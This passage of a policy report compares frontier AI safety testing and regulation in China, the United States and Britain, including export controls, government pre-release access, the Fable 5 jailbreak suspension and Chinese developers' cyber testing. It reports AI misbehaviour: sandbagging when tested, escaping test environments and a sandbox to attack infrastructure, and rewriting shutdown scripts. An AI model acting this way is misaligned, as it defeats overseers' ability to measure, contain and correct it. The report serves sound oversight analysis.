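The third bank prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Some of these overlap with extreme misuse, since the first group includes promoting terrorism and violence. But the standard does not test whether the model gives a novice real help with a pathogen or can attack a network.

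A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive or inaccurate text, where each answer usually does little harm, but it would be a poor standard for questions about weapons, where one detailed answer could matter more than hundreds of correct refusals. The tests also measure the service with its safeguards on, so the regulator learns little about what the model could do without them.

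The Interim Measures regulate services, so they apply when a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, but they do not seem to cover uploading open weights for others to download. A Chinese developer can therefore need approval for its app while publishing the underlying model without a comparable check.

Penalties come mostly from older laws. Duan, in *China AI Note*, lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among the binding rules in force in February 2026. Where those laws contain no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. A clause on AI added to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 calls for stronger risk monitoring and assessment but doesn't specify a test.

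### Guidance that may become binding

Chinese officials have written about extreme risks in increasing detail, but mostly in documents that companies don't have to follow. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as a "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for more detailed rules.

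Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that people could misuse a model's knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted it as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went much further on how models behave. The committee warns that a model may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators and hide its real abilities. It cites reports of models that deliberately performed worse after noticing a test, and of others that broke out of test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores. It also discusses AI that improves itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risks.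 It lists weaknesses of both open models and closed ones, whose safeguards outsiders can't easily audit.

These are largely the same problems that Western testers had found. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told China Central Television that the framework is not mandatory for Chinese companies but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee products (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

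Officials acknowledge that the testing is incomplete. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's technical centre said there was an urgent need to fill gaps in regular professional testing of safety guardrails, and in tests for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun, of a state research institute that helped write the framework, described a system that would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If the authorities build that system and apply it to dangerous abilities, China would have independent checks on extreme risks tied to a working approval process, which no Western government has.

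Chinese guidance has become a national standard before. GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of a technical document that the same committee issued in 2024, which regulators were already using to review chatbots before it became a standard. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no question bank or pass rate for them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that plans from early 2025 for further technical standards included frontier risks.

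In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, so it may largely automate the existing approach. It will include jailbreak tests, which are relevant to misuse, but none of the announced dimensions would measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

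### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed rules that come closer to regulating dangerous abilities. The commerce and science ministries would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, and companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

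For the first time, a Chinese model's cyberattack capabilities could affect whether its developer may publish the weights. The effect depends on how broadly officials interpret the restriction. General-purpose models can find flaws and write exploits without being designed for it, so a broad reading would cover most strong coding models, while a narrow one might cover only specialised tools. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers have also promoted open weights by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. A broad restriction would undercut that argument.

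AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes access through application programming interfaces (APIs), so a foreign customer could still use a restricted model over the internet. This makes some sense as a safety measure, because developers keep control of the models they host. But much of the draft has other aims. It would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", regardless of the models' size or how dangerous they are.

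Early signs suggest that Beijing does not intend to end open releases. Within a week of the proposal, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release their models openly and license them abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). In its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI also described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

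The United States had already used export law more abruptly in June 2026, when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Export law thus lets both governments stop a model from spreading, but it does not require developers in either country to test for extreme risks first. The account that reported the approval of DeepSeek and MiniMax mentioned no test of their models' capabilities.

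## Government testing in the United States and Britain

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law that requires developers to submit models for government testing before release. Both governments test many of the leading American models under voluntary agreements with the companies. The American arrangements became harder to distinguish from compulsory ones in 2026, after US officials forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to limit a release.

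The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main point of contact with industry for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI is its British counterpart.

### What a government tester receives

NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. UK AISI gets similar access for its cyber ranges. It tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and would have underestimated the model if it had received only the earlier version.

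Testers need more than the model itself. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government early access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work with the government's evaluators, and computing power for the tests. Background documents also help, because testers can learn from them what the developer has already measured and which tools bring out the model's best performance. It isn't clear how many such documents CAISI gets. The administration did not disclose the terms of its agreements, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

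Since the summer of 2026, an American framework has allowed government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. That is enough for most cyber tests, since the models that solved AISI's hardest range typically needed less than two days, and testers can run several copies at once. Thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in Massachusetts.

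Governments can also draw on secret knowledge. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies contribute through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. A company's biologists can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but officials who study foreign weapons programmes may also know whether it solves a problem that has held those programmes back. Secret test questions are also unlikely to have leaked into a model's training data. But a developer who can't see the questions will find it hard to spot a mistake in the test or fix the weakness it revealed.

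The findings go mainly to the developer and other parts of government. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to change. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, but NIST's announcement gave no results. UK AISI has published more about American models, including detailed results for Mythos Preview and both Astra models.

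### The first agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute set up TRAINS that November, and the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

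CAISI had already done dozens of evaluations before the May announcement, so *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* overstates the change in testing when it calls the announcement a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. The government's interest in who could use the models was newer. Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations so they could fix their software. About a week before the new agreements, the White House said it opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 more.

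The White House gave two reasons: national security, and doubt that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those organisations and the government. The second reason concerns the government's own use of the model, not whether the model was safe to share. This shows a conflict of interest in government testing, because the government that assesses a model may also want to use it.

### The June 2026 order

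President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. The main change was to cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

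The order's text, which appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with several steps:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
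- If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the process does not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is poor at hacking, although CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if a test has worrying results. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

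The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train models to pass, but the reason for keeping the rules of the process secret is less clear.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

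Ten days after signing the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous cyber abilities.

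On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The directive followed a warning from Amazon, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. A coalition of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem.

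The public case for the ban is therefore weak. Most of the details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back on sale, and officials may have had concerns they didn't disclose. But several of the models in Anthropic's comparison were publicly available, so other researchers could check its claim. If the claim is right, attackers lost very little when Fable was withdrawn.

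On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. In his letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

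Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led another part of the government to impose a ban.

Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same work. A shared scale would make decisions more predictable, but the companies drafting it sell models or access to them, so the government has good reason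 to want its own.

### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced on 26 June that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily restrict GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) noted that the framework for voluntary reviews was incomplete at the time.

In July CNBC cited two people who said the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report.

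These accounts may differ mainly in their definition of approval. No published rule required OpenAI to accept the limits. But the company announced them while Fable was still off the market, so it had a strong reason not to refuse.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the White House published an accord in which six companies promised to strengthen their internal safety controls. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later reports list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in its place. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not on the list. The accord's full name refers to "super intelligence", but the administration uses that term for AI in general.

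The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", and says federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

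The accord set no dates. The companies agreed to some in early December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
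| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

Most of the signers already had staff who monitor safety, so the auditors are probably the most important addition. But Stan notes that the companies have no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then release several models before the auditor reported anything. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote. Illinois's audit law has the same weakness.

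The accord adds a check inside each company but doesn't give government testers any new access. Separately, the administration's task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

### Britain's access and its limits

UK AISI has the stronger public record. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other countries' institutes and independent testers use its free testing software, Inspect. AISI's published cyber results have been unusually useful to outsiders because it tests competing companies' models on the same cyber ranges.

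AISI has no legal power to compel access to new models, and Parliament would have to legislate to create one. Because the leading companies are American, Britain's access depends on the US government's attitude as well as the companies' goodwill.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners.

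A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". In June, however, AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Both accounts could be true if American agencies tested Fable first. By September, AISI was not receiving some models at all. Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

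The American reasoning makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in government software, because officials need time to repair them and sharing the model with more testers creates more places where it could leak or escape. AISI's containment failure that summer strengthens this argument. But British testers can notice things that American ones miss, and they can't influence a release if they get the model after launch. By then, they may also have access only to the public version, with its safeguards on.

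On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, so American developers could again give Britain early access without angering the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when Reuters asked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The disruption began before the first report, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1.

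British testing has clearly continued, because AISI would have needed OpenAI's cooperation for its Zero Energy runs of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. But AISI published the results after the model's release, so the results don't show whether AISI had access to the model before the public did.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for private British testing firms, which a national body could then certify, and do more research on problems such as tracing what AI agents have done. Both could be worthwhile, but neither would replace early access. Private testers also need a developer's permission, and certification would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to give it.

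### Joint tests

Ten other countries have set up institutes similar to AISI, and some institutes have tested models together. In November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American and British institutes published their joint pre-release evaluation of the model. The American institute found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

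The same month, American, British and Singaporean experts led a wider trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The trial covered the model's general knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent facts, none of which is an extreme risk. Its most useful finding was that small differences in method could affect the results. Two governments acting in good faith could therefore reach different conclusions about a model because they had set up the same test differently.

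### Voluntary or compulsory access

Speed is one of the better arguments for keeping government testing voluntary. The US institute signed its first agreements within a year of the Bletchley summit, without having to wait for Congress. The two sides can also change an agreement quickly when a new kind of risk appears, whereas a 2024 law specifying particular tests would probably have required several that current models pass every time.

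Voluntary access may also make developers more candid. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers explain which prompts and tools work best, or mention a worrying result that nobody asked about. A company that expects to be punished for what a regulator finds has a reason to share as little as possible. This argument is now weaker in the United States, where Anthropic cooperated with government testers before Fable's launch and still received a ban three days after the launch.

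*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* opposes government-imposed tests for other reasons. It argues that they would slow American developers relative to foreign ones, and that large companies might use the rules to hold back open-source competitors. It favors letting standard tests emerge from the market. The delay is a real drawback, though 30 days is short compared with the months companies spend developing a model. The market is poorly suited to developing tests that depend on classified knowledge, which private firms can't normally use.

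The main objection to a voluntary system is that access can end at any time. AISI lost access in September without any change in British law, and a company could withdraw it just as easily if a test threatened an important launch. Developers are most likely to refuse testing when they expect a bad result.

Political pressure is a problem for companies as well as for testers. BGR reported fears in the industry that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. In some ways the events of June were worse for developers than a mandatory system would have been, because officials could block a model without first publishing a standard, giving detailed reasons or hearing an appeal. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reprinted the company's response, in which Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted it to do so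 through a process set out in law. Anthropic later called for such rules to apply equally to all frontier developers. Its call is partly self-interested, since large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, but the Fable case supports it.

A voluntary system is also hard to judge when findings are unpublished. CAISI's evaluations may have led developers to fix dozens of serious problems, or very few. A law could require each government tester to disclose which version of a model it tested, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The tester would publish this when the model is released or soon after, and keep the dangerous details secret. This would reveal little to an attacker, and it would let outsiders see when a tester had only a few days to work or had access only to the public version.

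Britain might not be able to fully enforce a law that made early testing a condition of selling a model there. If the US government used export controls to forbid an American company from sharing its model, the company could comply with both governments only by staying out of the British market.

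## How Chinese developers and institutes test

When a Chinese company publishes no test results, outsiders usually can't tell whether it ran no tests or kept the results private. Chow reported in 2025, in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack ability. The only source was an unnamed person, who did not make clear which models DeepSeek had tested or when. DeepSeek did not comment. The report gives no information about how good the tests were, but it is a reason not to treat a company's silence as proof that it doesn't test.

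DeepSeek has been more open about how it trains models. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in a task to earn a reward. That work is relevant to loss of control, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

In the second half of 2026, several Chinese developers began to explain publicly how dangerous abilities affected their release decisions. Z.ai did so first.

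### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Subscribers could use the hosted model that day, but Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model further and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

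The concern with GLM-5.3 was cyberattack. The model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says that it developed "faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai had not planned how much better the model would become at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

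| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | 29 of 869 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | 39 of 869 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

These figures come from the model card, which lists the Claude scores under Fable 5. However, Fable 5 routes cyber tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, and DeepLearning.AI attributes the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5.

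GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little, because all eight models on the card scored between 77% and 85%. Scores on the exploit tests differed much more, with GLM-5.3 well ahead of Kimi K3 but well behind the two American models. Its 54.4% on ExploitBench averages partial credit across three revisions of each task, so it isn't the share of cases in which the model took full control.

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 at its maximum reasoning setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and published its settings in unusual detail. For ExploitGym, it adjusted each model's time limit for its writing speed, using 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze's *GLM-5.3* interprets this as giving the models equal numbers of tokens. Z.ai's footnote could also mean that GLM-5.3 was allowed almost three times as many tokens as Kimi K3, which would exaggerate its lead. noze also points out that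 Z.ai did not itself run the American models on ExploitGym.

### What the delay achieved

Z.ai's stated aim was to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence (杨, *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit functions for vetted security partners. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), it also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and users can remove it.

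DeepLearning.AI reports that vetted security partners took part in the two weeks of evaluation. Z.ai has named some of its partners in a related exercise that began before the launch, in which more than ten security teams had searched real software for flaws since GLM-5.2. They included teams from Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. According to 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, they found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 flaws of medium or high severity, and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) also lists Nankai University and the security firms Venustech, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak. This work shows that the models are useful to defenders, but it doesn't test whether the weights were safe to publish.

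It is hard to tell what changed during the delay, because the model card contains no refusal rates and does not compare the model before and after hardening. The card's CyberGym and ExploitBench scores match those Z.ai published at launch. Either the hardening left the model's attack skills intact, or Z.ai did not publish new scores afterward.

Z.ai announced the release of the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). noze dates their publication to 25 August, so Z.ai may have uploaded them before announcing the release.

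The licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model. However, companies that offer it as a service and have annual revenue above $10 billion, including affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause applies mainly to the largest cloud companies, which already have security staff, and does not stop criminals from running the model on their own computers. It probably protects Z.ai's business more than the public. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence without the clause, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

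Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published weights. The two-week delay gave software owners a little more time to fix the flaws that Z.ai's partners had reported, but that is a short time for such repairs. The case for release therefore depended mostly on what the model could do without safeguards. Z.ai published good evidence on that, but it did not say what score would have led it to keep the weights private.

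### How Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to remove some of its model's hacking ability during training. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had taken cyber-related data out of the model's training text and reinforcement learning while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

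Comparing two similar versions is a good design because it helps isolate the effect of the missing data, but that effect was modest. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot only slowed the growth of the model's attack ability. Outsiders also can't tell from an internal test what a difference of 9.5 points would mean in a real attack.

The effect of removing data should last longer than that of refusal training, because someone who downloads the weights would have to teach the model the missing skill rather than just unlock it. A strong coding model may learn quickly, though. The most useful further test would be to train K3.1 Pro on cyber tasks and measure how much effort it takes to recover the lost points.

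Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, this limit would still let Moonshot publish weights as capable as a model that Anthropic or OpenAI offers only to vetted users. Moonshot also had a legal reason to act, because a week earlier the Chinese government had proposed restricting exports of technology for finding software flaws. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

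MiniMax followed in December with a similar approach for M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. It restricted some abilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax said that, during tests and training, M4 had broken some published cryptographic schemes and combined flaws to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences in response. This is one of the most serious findings any Chinese developer has disclosed, though how to interpret it depends on whether MiniMax had instructed the model to attempt those attacks.

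### DeepSeek's rules for open weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on four risks: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the policy includes tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether safeguards work.

DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Before publishing weights, it must test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect the hosted service, because those filters don't come with the download (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

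In a test by Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Testing only the hosted service would have produced the lower figure, but someone who downloads the weights would get a rate closer to the higher one.

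DeepSeek places each model in a tier for each area of risk:

| Tier | Ability compared with other models | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the hosted frontier | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
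| L3 | At least equal to the hosted frontier | Approval by the committee, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability. An L3 model therefore stays private unless the company can make a case for publishing it. Few developers of open-weight models have committed to anything as strict.

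A model's tier depends heavily on the choice of test. Under DeepSeek's tiers, GLM-5.3's CyberGym score would have put it in L3, because it beat the best hosted models on the card, but its ExploitBench score would have put it in L2. A model's tier can also change as competitors release models. Once another company publishes a stronger open-weight model, an L2 model can become L1 without becoming any safer, which is the usual weakness of judging models by their marginal risk.

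The ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, safety, law and product, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the record of an L3 model's safety margin internally, so outsiders will know that a margin is required but may be unable to check how large it was or who judged it sufficient.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and the industry pledges

There is much less public evidence about Alibaba and ByteDance. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, but this doesn't show what the department tests. Most available results on the two companies' models come from others. For example, Z.ai's model card gives Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max a score of 78.5% on CyberGym.

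In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, pledged to have safety teams, red-team their models and be more transparent. They set no capability thresholds and did not promise to publish results on extreme risks, so a company could keep its promise to test without any public evidence that it had.

Published assessments have remained rare. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article about Chinese AI, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. The figure is only a rough guide, because it excludes private assessments and counting minor versions as releases would lower the share.

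### Official tests of coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, plays a central role in AI standards, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. In November 2025 it published full test results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* (2025) reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable.

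Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously 53.7% of the time. These results are worrying, but they don't show uplift, since nobody measured what the same people could do without the models. The results also combine the models' skill with their willingness to help, and skill matters more for open-weight models.

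CAICT covered cyberattacks in detail but did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It gave loss of control a medium-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's first study

The broadest Chinese testing comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July that year. Eight were from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten were Western. The laboratory sorted its results into the green, yellow and red zones of the framework it had written with Concordia AI.

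| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Puzzles and complete attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Troubleshooting laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
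| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but this is only partly reassuring because the study left out some of the most capable models of the time. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, for example, but not the stronger Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May. Several of the models it tested were small, including two from Alibaba with only seven or eight billion parameters.

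The laboratory's result for biology is similar to Anthropic's for Opus 4, and it said it needed more detailed threat modelling to go further. Its result for AI research is not comparable with METR's time horizon, because the laboratory tested whether a model would secretly pursue its own goal, while METR measures how much work a model can do. A model could score well on the laboratory's test and still greatly speed up AI research.

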